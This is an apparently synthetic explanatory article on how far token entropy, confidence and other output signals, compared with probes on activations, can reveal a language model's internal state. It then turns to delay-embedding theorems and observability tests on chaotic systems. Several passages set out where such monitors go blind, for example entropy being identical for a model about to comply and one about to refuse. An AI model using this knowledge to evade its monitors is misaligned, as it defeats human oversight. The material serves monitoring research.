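# What token entropy and other output signals reveal about a language model's internal state

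## What a language model computes and what its output signals report

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Token entropy summarises the probabilities at one step in a single number. It is low when nearly all of the probability is on one token and high when many tokens share it. Calculating it while the model runs takes very little extra computation, which makes it attractive for monitoring. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026), for example, uses it to estimate which kinds of question a model answers poorly.

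AI safety is concerned with more than wrong answers. A model can make a false statement as fluently as a true one, or act on an instruction that the person reading its output never saw. Any evidence of this that is missing from the text must be in the internal state, which is everything the model has computed and still holds at a given moment. How much a few numbers per token can reveal about that state depends on what the model computes and how those numbers are produced.

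### One token's path through the model

Most large language models are transformers, a design in which a token passes through a stack of similar layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write out the steps for Qwen2.5, a family of openly downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model first looks the token up in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer then adds to this vector twice. With h for the vector that enters a layer:

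h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes each token position separately. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, because what an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

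Attention is the only step that carries information from one token to another. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's residual stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of the corresponding values to the current token's stream. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software stores them instead of recomputing them. When the model starts on a new token, it works from that token's identity and the stored keys and values, with nothing else carried over from earlier tokens.

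After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is one score per vocabulary token, the logits, written z. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), with the sum over all tokens u

Here τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Software draws the next token from p, and the cycle repeats with that token as input.

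Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that is small by current standards, can illustrate the scale because its dimensions are public. Its developer, Qwen, lists 7.61 billion parameters and 28 layers on the model's download page. *Reviser* (2026) gives the width of the residual stream as 3,584 numbers and the vocabulary as 152,064 entries. Counted once after each layer, the residual stream comes to 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 numbers per token. The model also stores 28,672 numbers per token as keys and values, which it derives from the stream. Entropy, by comparison, is one number per token.

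These counts somewhat exaggerate the gap, because much of the information in the numbers is redundant. Hu and colleagues found that the second half of the layers mostly makes small refinements to what the first half computed. A monitor may also need only one yes-or-no fact from the hundred thousand numbers, and a series of entropy values may reveal more than any single value.

### The output signals

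An output signal is a number, or a handful of numbers, computed from the logits at each token without access to activations (the intermediate vectors inside the model). The best known is token entropy, in the form that Claude Shannon gave it:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), with the sum over all tokens v

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy can range from 0 to 11.9 nats. Entropy is easier to interpret when converted to the effective number of candidates, e to the power H, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. *Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes this number as 2 to the power H, with H in bits.

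Confidence is the probability of the most likely next token, max p(v). High confidence means that one token has nearly all the probability. Confidence can be as high in a false sentence as in a true one, so it doesn't measure whether the sentence is true.

Both of these describe the distribution before the software draws a token. The log-probability of the chosen token y, ln p(y), also depends on which token was drawn. Its negative is called surprise, and entropy is the average surprise expected before the draw. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes surprise from entropy and also uses the difference between them, which is large when an unlikely token appears where the distribution was concentrated. That can happen when someone else has written the token into the model's output.

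The last signal compares two tokens that the observer names in advance, a and b:

margin = ln p(a) − ln p(b) = (z(a) − z(b)) / τ

The sum in the softmax cancels, so the margin is the difference between two logits, scaled by the temperature, and can be positive or negative. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) calculate six signals, one of which is the gap between the two highest token probabilities. That gap is never negative because it subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest, whichever tokens those belong to.

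A small example shows why the sign matters. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the next token, either "comply" or "refuse", decides the response. In case A, the model gives "comply" a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1. In case B, the probabilities are reversed.

| Signal | Case A: "comply" at 0.9 | Case B: "refuse" at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
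| Gap between the two leading probabilities | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-probability of the chosen token, if the likelier one is drawn | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Margin of "comply" over "refuse" | +2.197 | −2.197 |

These situations are opposites for anyone monitoring the model, yet four of the five signals are identical. Measuring them more precisely would not help. Entropy, confidence and the gap depend only on the sorted list of probabilities, so they stay the same when two tokens swap probabilities. The margin does change, because it depends on which token has which probability. But to use it, someone has to know beforehand which tokens matter, and in practice a refusal can begin with many different words.

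Customers of a commercial model rarely get the whole distribution. According to *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 log-probabilities per token. Researchers then use top-k signals, calculated from only the k most likely tokens, but their formulas differ. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro add up the entropy terms for those k tokens, which gives a partial sum C. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) first divides the k probabilities by their total M so that they add up to 1, which gives an entropy of C/M + ln M. Neither version can exceed the full entropy.

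How far they fall short depends on the tail, the tokens outside the top k. When an interface returns properly normalised log-probabilities, subtraction gives the tail's total probability, as *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) points out, but its distribution over the remaining tokens stays unknown. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 tokens hold between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the probability across 12 models. In the worst case, where the tail is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, a 5 per cent tail would add about 0.75 nats for Qwen2.5-7B, more than twice the entropy in the example above. A 0.3 per cent tail would add 0.05 nats.

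In practice, the missing tail appears to affect entropy much less. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and exact entropy, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro saw little difference when they repeated their analysis with the full vocabulary. Twenty tokens are probably enough for a detector that only separates high entropy from low. They may not be enough to compute the margin between two named tokens, because the interface gives only an upper limit on the probability of a token missing from the list.

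Some customers can no longer get log-probabilities at all. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request may include them only when the reasoning effort is set to "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. For these two models, only OpenAI can use output signals that depend on log-probabilities.

### Four levels of access

What a monitor can find out about a model depends on the source of the signals it receives, and the number of values in a signal is a poor guide to that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists thirteen signals that each consist of one number per token. Some of them summarise attention weights or the residual stream, so they are as compact as entropy but can't be computed without access to the inside of the model.

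A monitor with access to **output signals only** receives entropy, confidence or similar values for each token, without the words. This is the most restricted form of access, but it also requires the least storage and is the least intrusive for users.

**The full next-token distribution.** The monitor receives all 152,064 probabilities with their labels, and can calculate every output signal from them, including any margin. If it also has the output matrix, and that matrix is not degenerate, it can recover the final normalised vector. This is possible because each margin is a linear equation in the vector's 3,584 numbers, and there are far more independent pairs of tokens than unknowns. The monitor still lacks the other 27 layers, so it misses anything that the model computed early and cancelled later.

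A reader who has only the text can judge what it openly states. Someone who also has the weights (the model's learned parameters) and the complete token sequence can run the model again and obtain every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This is possible because the computation from tokens to logits involves no chance. Chance enters only when each token is drawn, and the text records the result. The sequence must include every token the model processed, so a reader cannot reliably reproduce the activations if the operator keeps a system prompt secret or the interface withholds some of the model's reasoning.

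**All activations.** The monitor reads the internal state directly. For open models this takes a few lines of code, because a standard library returns the residual stream after every layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that, for the Qwen2 and Llama designs, the last vector returned is already normalised, while the others are raw. For closed models, normally only the developer has this access.

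These levels can't be strictly ranked by how much information they give a monitor. Text doesn't provide entropy values unless the monitor also has the model's weights, and a list of entropy values doesn't include the text, so a monitor with both has more information than a monitor with only one.

### Target properties, probes and AUROC

A useful monitor only has to recover a target property, not all 100,352 numbers. A target property is some function of the internal state, such as whether the model takes its own statement to be false, and one state has many of them. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic, then asked of the same runs whether the context contained an error and whether the error would spoil the final answer. A signal can be good for answering one of these questions and useless for the other. In principle, recovering a target property requires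 that any two internal states that produce the same record also agree on that property. Cases A and B don't meet this requirement if the record is a single entropy value and the target property is which response is more likely.

Researchers with access to a model's activations usually use a linear probe, a small classifier trained on those activations to predict a labelled property. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2017. Developers can use such probes as monitors. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe consists of 3,584 weights and an offset. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by its weight, adds the products and the offset, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Goel and colleagues deliberately kept their probes this simple because a more flexible classifier might reach high accuracy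 by learning complicated rules of its own. A linear probe succeeds only if the property can be read along a single direction in the activations.

Researchers mostly compare probes with output signals using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In a collection of cases A and B, entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling them apart, and the margin has an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC does not specify where to set the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if the target behaviour is rare.

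The example is deliberately extreme because it has one token, two candidates and a target that depends only on the labels. Real monitors process thousands of tokens, and many target properties can be detected in more than one place. Which target properties can a monitor recover at each level of access?

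## When one measured signal determines a hidden state: the delay embedding theorems

A single entropy value cannot show whether a model is about to comply or refuse. But a monitor normally receives a series of values, which together may identify a state that no single value could. Mathematicians have studied an idealised form of this problem since around 1980, in which an observer tries to work out a system's changing hidden state from a record of one number per step. Under the right conditions, a few readings are enough to determine the whole state.

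The problem came from experiments on turbulence in which a fluid fills the gap between two cylinders and its flow becomes irregular as the inner cylinder turns faster. The fluid's state is its velocity at every point, but the experimenters recorded only one component of velocity at one point. In *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (1981), Floris Takens looked for a way to tell from such a record whether the irregularity came from a strange attractor, a set of states, often fractal, on which the motion settles and stays chaotic. He assumed that the settled motion has only finitely many dimensions, although the space of possible flows has infinitely many. According to Robinson (2005), Dirk Aeyels first showed that one signal can be enough to determine the state, but Takens's theorem gives more information and is now better known.

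### Takens's theorem

Let x be a state, T the rule that turns each state into the next one, and s the measurement function, which turns a state into the number that the instrument records. The theorem concerns states that form a compact manifold of dimension d. If T is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and s is smooth, then for a generic pair (T, s) the map

x → (s(x), s(Tx), s(T²x), …, s(T²ᵈx))

gives a one-to-one smooth copy of the state space inside a space of 2d + 1 dimensions. T²x means that the rule has acted twice. The list of readings on the right is a delay embedding of x.

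A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, such as a circle (d = 1) or the surface of a ball (d = 2). The dimension d is how many numbers it takes to specify a state near a given one. "Compact" rules out spaces with missing edges or states that run off to infinity. Because T has an inverse, two different states never lead to the same next state, so the present determines the past as well as the future. "Smooth" means at least twice continuously differentiable. In a one-to-one smooth copy, different states always have different delay embeddings, and a small change to the state in any direction changes the readings by an amount of comparable order. "Generic" roughly means "all but exceptional", and the exceptions matter enough that we start with an example.

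If different states always have different delay embeddings, any function of the state is also a function of the delay embedding. So when the theorem applies, 2d + 1 readings determine every target property. They also determine the next reading, because it too is a function of the current state.

### A point on a circle

Suppose a point moves around a circle and advances by a fixed angle α at each step. The state is its angle θ, so d = 1 and the theorem requires three readings. The instrument records the horizontal coordinate, cos θ.

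If the first reading is 0.5, the point is at 60° or 300°. With α = 90°, the next reading is −0.87 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, which settles the matter. For other angles, the identity

cos(θ + α) = cos θ cos α − sin θ sin α

lets the observer solve for sin θ by dividing by sin α. Two readings therefore give both coordinates of the point, unless α is a multiple of 180° (π radians), when sin α is zero. In that case the second reading repeats the first or reverses its sign, and the observer learns nothing new.

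When the step is 180°, no other continuous signal would do better. The difference between the readings at a point and at the opposite point changes sign when the point moves halfway around the circle, so it must be zero somewhere along the way. This means that some pair of opposite states gives the same reading. Since the point only jumps back and forth between these two states, the record is the same constant number whichever state came first.

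The point in the table moves by 90° at each step. For each of three signals, the table compares two starting angles that give the same first reading.

| Signal | Starting angle | First four readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cos θ | 60° | 0.5, −0.87, −0.5, 0.87 |
| cos θ | 300° | 0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87 |
| 2 cos θ + cos 2θ | 90° | −1, −1, −1, 3 |
| 2 cos θ + cos 2θ | 180° | −1, −1, 3, −1 |
| cos 2θ | 60° | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |
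| cos 2θ | 240° | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |

The first signal needs two readings, the second needs three, and the third never separates the two states.

### Why 2d + 1 readings are enough

The number of readings comes from counting dimensions. Reconstruction fails if two different states have the same readings. It takes 2d numbers to specify a pair of states, d for each. Requiring the two states to agree on a reading adds one equation, which normally lowers the dimension of the set of solutions by one. After 2d readings, a few isolated pairs may still agree, and one more reading normally eliminates them.

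The signal 2 cos θ + cos 2θ has exactly one such pair. Plotting the second reading against the first for every angle gives a closed curve that crosses itself at a right angle, where 90° and 180° both give (−1, −1). A slight change to the signal moves the crossing but doesn't remove it. A third reading adds a dimension, in which one strand passes over the other. The signal cos θ needs only two readings because its curve happens to be a circle.

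Hassler Whitney had already proved a similar result for 2d + 1 separate measurement functions. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2022) note in *Prediction of Dynamical Systems from Time-Delayed Measurements with Self-Intersections* that the number 2d + 1 in Whitney's theorem cannot be lowered. Separate instruments are often unavailable, and Gutman (2015) explains in *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* that Takens's theorem allows one instrument to replace them by taking readings at successive times. This makes the proof harder because all the readings come from the same function, so a change that separates one pair of states might give another pair the same readings.

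Takens first dealt with short cycles, where a state returns to itself within 2d + 1 steps, so the readings repeat before there are enough of them. He imposed conditions on T that rule out degenerate cycles, and showed that under these conditions a generic signal works near the remaining ones. Away from short cycles, the states x, Tx, …, T²ᵈx are all different, so he could change s near one of them without changing the readings at the others. This let him adjust s until neighbouring states had different delay embeddings.

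To handle pairs of states that are further apart, Takens covered the space with small patches and added an adjustable bump to s on each patch. The bumps provide enough independent adjustments that an arbitrarily small combination of them removes every remaining coincidence. Finally, if T and s give a one-to-one smooth copy of a compact space, they still do after any sufficiently small change to them. *Embedding Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Huke, 2006) gives the whole proof in detail, along with the topology it uses.

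### What "generic" excludes

The signal cos 2θ has the same value at opposite points of the circle. Any rotation keeps opposite points opposite, so two states half a turn apart give identical records however long the observer waits, and the record cannot determine whether the point is in the left or the right half. Unless the step is a multiple of 90°, the record does determine which line through the centre the point lies on, and so any property that opposite points share. With steps of 90°, the record determines less, because starting angles of 60° and 120° also give identical records.

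Token entropy has a comparable symmetry, since it stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities. On the circle, states that give the same first reading also give the same later readings, because the rule of motion preserves the symmetry. If the rule broke the symmetry, later readings could distinguish those states. Whether text generation breaks the symmetry of entropy in this way is a separate question.

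In Takens's theorem, "generic" means that the pairs (T, s) that work form an open and dense set. Dense means that there is a working pair arbitrarily close to any pair that fails. Open means that every working pair has some room around it in which all pairs work. The failing signal cos 2θ illustrates both. Add a small amount of two other waves:

s(θ) = cos 2θ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ sin θ

For steps of 90°, a short calculation shows that three readings identify every state unless c₁ and c₂ are both zero, which is a single point in the plane of their possible values.

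That makes cos 2θ a rare exception among mathematical functions, but people don't choose measurement functions at random. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) points out that practitioners often have little control over the measurement function. A simple formula is also more likely than a random function to have a symmetry. A theorem about generic pairs allows any given pair to be an exception, so someone has to check whether a particular signal works.

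### "Almost every" signal, and fractal sets of states

A property can be generic in Takens's sense without being probable, because an open and dense set can be very small. For example, we can put an open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1 and make the intervals shrink so fast that their lengths add up to less than 0.01. Together they form an open and dense set, yet a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has less than a 1 per cent chance of landing in it.

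In 1991, Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli replaced it with prevalence, a version of "almost every" for spaces of functions. A property is prevalent if there is a fixed, finite-dimensional family of adjustments such that, for any starting function, adding a random adjustment from the family gives a function with the property with probability one. In their theorem the adjustments are polynomials. In the circle example, the adjustments to cos 2θ are c₁ cos θ + c₂ sin θ, which work because two randomly chosen coefficients are both zero with probability zero.

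Their theorem also holds the rule T fixed and varies only the signal. Takens's version permits a small change to the system itself, which an experimenter usually can't make. Fixing the rule requires an explicit condition on short cycles. In *A Probabilistic Takens Theorem*, Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018) state that for n readings and every p below n, the set of states that return after p steps must have dimension less than p/2. With three readings, rotating a circle by 180° violates this condition because every point returns after two steps, and the circle's dimension, 1, is not less than 2/2. Rotating it by 90° satisfies the condition because no point returns before the fourth step.

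The theorem by Sauer and his co-authors can also require fewer readings. Many systems settle onto an attractor that is much smaller than the space around it and may be fractal, so its dimension may not be a whole number. The theorem uses box-counting dimension, which is D for a set if the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover it grows like 1/ε to the power D as ε shrinks. It requires more than 2D readings. For an attractor of dimension 2.1 inside a manifold of dimension 1,000, five readings are enough, while Takens's theorem requires 2,001.

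*Prevalence of Delay Embeddings with a Fixed Observation Function* (2018) identifies a minor gap in the 1991 proof. It also keeps the signal fixed, for instance as the first coordinate of the state, and varies the rule instead. This is closer to the situation of an observer who can't change the instrument. The proof for the first coordinate needs 4d + 2 readings, though the same researchers' earlier work suggests that 2d + 1 would be enough.

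### Fewer readings if rare ambiguities are acceptable

The theorems so far guarantee that every pair of states can be told apart. An observer may only need a method that works for almost every state. With the signal 2 cos θ + cos 2θ, two readings fail to identify the state only when it is 90° or 180°. A random starting angle has zero probability of being exactly either of these, so two readings are enough with probability one.

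Barański and colleagues proved this in general in 2018. For almost every signal, n readings identify the state with probability one if n is greater than the dimension of the set of states, rather than twice that dimension. They could also use Hausdorff dimension, another measure of fractal size, which is never larger than box-counting dimension and sometimes much smaller. The theorem still requires a condition on short cycles, but a weaker one.

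Shroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke conjectured in 1998 that about half the usual number of readings would typically allow almost certain prediction. Researchers relied on this for years before it was proved, including in a study of brain activity in focal epilepsy. In *On the Shroer–Sauer–Ott–Yorke Predictability Conjecture for Time-Delay Embeddings* (2021), Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak proved the conjecture for ergodic systems, in which a single long run visits the different regions of the state space in representative proportions. They also found a smooth system where the conjecture, as originally worded, implies that one reading is enough, but for typical signals it is not. The original version fails because of the type of dimension it uses, and the conclusion holds for generic smooth systems if that is replaced with Hausdorff dimension.

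When readings have limited precision, the ambiguous states are no longer negligible. On the circle, if the observer can only distinguish readings to within 0.01, some states close to 90° and 180° also become ambiguous, about 0.3 per cent of the circle in all. Barański and colleagues (2022) give a general bound. As the precision ε gets finer, the probability of a state for which prediction goes badly wrong falls roughly at least as fast as ε to the power n − D, where n is the number of readings and D is the box-counting dimension. Each additional reading therefore multiplies the bound by about ε.

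Recovering the state makes it possible to predict the signal, but a signal can be perfectly predictable without revealing the state. A constant signal, for example, carries no information about the state. A less trivial example is the signal cos 2θ from a point that moves around a circle in steps of 90°. Each reading is the previous one with its sign reversed, so an observer can predict the signal perfectly without learning which half of the circle the point is in.

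### Rules that merge states, and signals that are only continuous

Takens's original theorem assumes a rule that never sends two states to the same place. Many processes do merge states, and information about the past can then be lost permanently. Suppose each step doubles the angle on a circle. Opposite points merge after one step, since 60° and 240° both go to 120°, so only the first reading could tell them apart. But by the same argument as for the half turn, any continuous signal has equal readings at some pair of opposite points. No continuous signal can therefore recover every starting angle under this rule, even from an endless record.

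Takens published a version for such rules in 2002. According to *Takens-Type Reconstruction Theorems of One-Sided Dynamical Systems on Compact Metric Spaces* (Kato, 2020), it shows that 2d + 1 readings from a generic pair determine the state at the last reading, T²ᵈx, but not necessarily the state at the first. An observer can therefore still determine the present state. Kato extended the result from manifolds to many other spaces, including fractals such as the Sierpiński gasket. The 2022 prediction theorem of Barański and colleagues also covers rules that merge states, and it requires no condition on cycles.

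Gutman proved that 2d + 1 readings also suffice for a generic signal that is only continuous, under a condition on short cycles. Here d is the covering dimension, which ignores how finely a set is broken up and can be far smaller than the box-counting dimension. Gutman gives the example of a space with infinite box-counting dimension but covering dimension zero, so a single reading is enough.

Gutman acknowledges that the practical value is doubtful. The signals that achieve this saving are typically not smooth, and physicists told him that smooth functions are the realistic model of laboratory measurements. None of these theorems covers a signal that takes only finitely many values, such as a coarsely rounded one. A fixed number of such readings can produce only finitely many different sequences, too few to distinguish infinitely many states.

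### Systems that receive input from outside

All of these theorems assume that the present state alone determines the next one. Forcing, which is input from outside while the system runs, breaks this assumption. Richter and Schreiber show the difficulty on the circle in *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*. They let the point's distance from the centre change at random at every step while the angle advances as before.

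The readings 0.5 and −0.87 no longer determine that the point is at 60°. They fit a point at 60° with radius 1 both times, but also a point at 45° whose radius was 0.71 at the first reading and 1.22 at the second. More readings don't help, because each one adds another unknown radius. If the observer knows the radii, dividing each reading by its radius brings back the original problem.

Jaroslav Stark and colleagues proved general theorems of this type in papers published between 1997 and 2003. In Richter and Schreiber's account of the random case, 2d + 1 readings identify the state for generic rules and signals and almost every forcing sequence, where d is the dimension of the forced system alone. But the correspondence between readings and states differs for each forcing sequence, so the observer has to know which sequence occurred. According to *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding*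 (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the result does not extend to general random systems, in which the noise itself has infinitely many dimensions.

Sometimes the signal reveals the forcing. In an electrocardiogram, the interval between heartbeats varies unpredictably, but the same recording shows how long each interval was. Richter and Schreiber also simulated a damped oscillator that received kicks of random strength. When successive kicks were at least one full oscillation apart, the delay embeddings reproduced the two-dimensional structure of the motion without any record of the kicks. When the kicks came within half an oscillation of each other, no clear structure appeared. The longer gaps helped because the system followed its own rule between kicks for long enough to leave a recognisable trace.

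### The conditions side by side

In the table, D is a fractal dimension of the set of states, and "few short cycles" is shorthand for the various conditions on states that soon return to themselves. A Lipschitz rule never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor.

| Theorem | Set of states | Rule | Signal | Readings | What the readings determine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takens, 1981 | Compact manifold of dimension d | Smooth with smooth inverse, generic | Smooth, generic | 2d + 1 | Every state |
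| Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli, 1991 | Compact set, possibly fractal | Any one-to-one Lipschitz rule with few short cycles | Almost every | More than 2D | Every state |
| Barański and colleagues, 2018 | Set with a probability distribution | One-to-one, locally Lipschitz, few short cycles | Almost every | More than D | The state, with probability one |
| Barański and colleagues, 2022 | Compact set with a probability distribution | Any Lipschitz rule, including those that merge states | Almost every | More than D | The next reading, with probability one |
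| Takens, 2002, as stated by Kato | Compact manifold of dimension d | Smooth, may merge states, generic | Smooth, generic | 2d + 1 | The latest state |
| Gutman, 2015 | Compact space of covering dimension d | Continuous, one-to-one, few short cycles | Continuous, generic | 2d + 1 | Every state |
| Stark and colleagues, stochastic version | Compact manifold of dimension d | Generic, with a known forcing sequence | Generic | 2d + 1 | Every state, for almost every forcing sequence |

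### From existence to a working method

Takens proved that a map from delay embeddings back to states exists but did not give a way to compute it. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues note that the map usually has no formula. They train a model to approximate it, using data that include both the signal and the full state. They have applied this method to sea surface temperatures and wind fields.

Without some cases in which the target property is already known, an observer can reconstruct the shape of the state space but can't label its points with that property. On the circle, plotting successive readings of an unknown signal may give a closed curve. The observer can follow the point around this curve but can't tell from the plot which place on it is 0°.

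The theorem also assumes exact readings, so noise is a problem. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that a delay embedding may place distant states close together and close states far apart, and that Takens's theorem gives no bound on the resulting errors. For example, the signal cos 2θ + 0.001 cos θ satisfies the theorem for steps of 90°. It swings between about −1 and 1, but readings from opposite states never differ by more than 0.002. An instrument with larger errors than that can't reliably separate opposite states from three readings. Some physical systems are nearly as hard to read in practice, even though the theorem applies to them.

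The strongest recent result on errors is by Śpiewak (2025), in *On the Regularity of Time-Delayed Embeddings with Self-Intersections*. Take a smooth invertible rule on a compact manifold of dimension d, and suppose that states with short cycles have probability zero. For almost every smooth signal and almost every state x, d + 1 readings are then enough to guarantee that

distance from x to y ≤ C × distance between their delay embeddings, for every other state y.

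An error in the readings therefore causes an error in the state at most C times as large. But C depends on the signal and on x, and the theorem gives no upper limit for C.

The theorems also don't show how much data is enough. They assume that the experimenter can take readings from every possible starting state, which Gutman calls plainly unrealistic. Takens was aware that the turbulence experiments provided only one or a few finite records, and he cites one with 8,192 readings. The dimension d is also normally unknown. Practitioners apply rules of thumb to the same record to estimate how many readings to combine and how far apart to take them.

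## When reconstruction fails: evidence from systems whose state is known

The delay embedding theorems do not establish whether a particular signal reveals the state of a particular system. Researchers who have the system's equations can check this by computing its full state at every moment and comparing it with what they reconstruct from one signal. Two chaotic systems, the Rössler and Lorenz systems, have served as test cases for decades. Each has only three variables, yet some signals never determine the state, and others determine it in theory but are useless once the readings are slightly noisy. Taking more readings fixes only some of these failures.

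### Rank tests for observability

A system is observable through a signal if different states always produce different records. As Aguirre, Portes and Letellier (2018) recount in *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability*, Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960 for linear systems. These have the form

dx/dt = Ax, s = Cx

where x is the list of n state variables, s is the signal, and A and C are fixed matrices. Differentiating the signal repeatedly gives s = Cx, s′ = CAx, s″ = CA²x and so on, with one prime for each derivative with respect to time. Each line is a new linear equation for the same unknown x. The observability matrix O collects the coefficients of the first n equations, so its rows are C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹. Kalman's rank condition says that the system is observable exactly when O has rank n. In that case n of its rows are independent, and the equations have only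 one solution. Higher derivatives add nothing, because in a linear system they are combinations of the first n.

The state of an object moving at constant velocity consists of its position and velocity. If the signal is the position, its derivative is the velocity, so O has rank 2. If the signal is the velocity, all its derivatives are zero, so O has rank 1 and no record of the signal, however long, determines the object's position.

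Hermann and Krener (1977) extended the test to nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*. Suppose dx/dt = f(x) and s = h(x). Each derivative of the signal is still some function of the current state, so there is a map

Φ: x → (s, s′, s″, …, s⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

Φ is closely related to a delay embedding, but it uses derivatives instead of successive readings. The observability matrix is now the Jacobian of Φ, the matrix of partial derivatives, which gives the effect of a small change in each state variable on each coordinate. If the Jacobian has rank n at some state, Φ is invertible near that state, so the signal and its derivatives determine the state locally. The Jacobian is the same everywhere in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one its rank can fall below n at some states.

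The nonlinear test checks only whether a state can be distinguished from its neighbours. For example, if a point moves steadily around a circle, the signal s = cos 2θ passes the test at every angle with s and s′ as coordinates, because cos 2θ and sin 2θ are never both zero. But opposite points on the circle give the same s and s′. A failed test can also mislead, because a few more derivatives sometimes restore the missing rank.

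### The Rössler system

Rössler's equations from 1976 are

x′ = −y − z

y′ = x + ay

z′ = b + z(x − c)

With the common choice a = b = 0.2 and c = 5.7, the state spirals outwards close to the plane z = 0, briefly rises to high z, and drops back towards the middle of the spiral.

Suppose an instrument records only y. The second equation then gives x, and differentiating once more gives z:

x = y′ − ay

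z = ay′ − y − y″

These formulas work at every state. The observability matrix is constant and has determinant 1, so every state is equally easy to recover.

An instrument that records z leads to different formulas:

x = c + (z′ − b)/z

y = (z′(x − c) − z″)/z − z

The formulas for recovering x and y from z and its derivatives both divide by z. The determinant of the observability matrix is −z², so the matrix loses rank at z = 0. This happens because the third equation reduces to z′ = b when z is zero, so the first two coordinates, z and z′, contain no information about x or y.

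Adding the third derivative as a fourth coordinate solves this problem. At z = 0, the derivatives are

z″ = b(x − c)

z‴ = b(x − c)² − 2by

so z″ gives x, and z‴ then gives y. Aguirre and colleagues show that the enlarged matrix has full rank on the plane. Four coordinates are fewer than the general 2d + 1 count would require for a three-dimensional state. But someone now has to calculate a third derivative from measured data, and each differentiation magnifies the noise.

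A yes-or-no test makes z with four coordinates look as good as y with three. Researchers therefore also grade signals with an observability coefficient, which Bernard Friedland proposed for linear systems in 1975:

δ = smallest eigenvalue of OᵀO / largest eigenvalue of OᵀO

The square root of δ is the ratio of the weakest to the strongest response of the coordinates to a small change in the state. If δ is close to 0, the state can change in some direction with almost no effect on the signal or its derivatives. For a nonlinear system, δ varies from state to state, so researchers summarise it over a long trajectory. Aguirre and colleagues use the average, while Shaa and Guet (2026) use the median in *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series*.

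| Signal | Determinant | Rank is lost at | Average δ (Aguirre and colleagues) | Median δ (Shaa and Guet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | 1 | no state | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| x | x − a − c | x = a + c | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| z | −z² | z = 0 | 0.006 | 0.0000000067 |

Both studies rank the signals in the same order. The average makes z look far better than the median does, because z is a reasonable signal during the brief excursions and almost worthless the rest of the time. Shaa and Guet found δ below 0.001 at 97.5 per cent of the sampled states.

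### Symmetry

The Lorenz system is a simplified model of convection:

x₁′ = σ(x₂ − x₁)

x₂′ = ρx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃

x₃′ = x₁x₂ − βx₃

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the Lorenz system's attractor has two wings. The state circles on one wing and crosses to the other at irregular intervals.

The equations stay the same if x₁ and x₂ both change sign. Every trajectory therefore has a mirror image on the other wing, with the same value of x₃ at every moment, so no record of x₃ can show which wing the state is on. Longer records, more precise readings and higher derivatives do not help, because they are also identical for the two trajectories.

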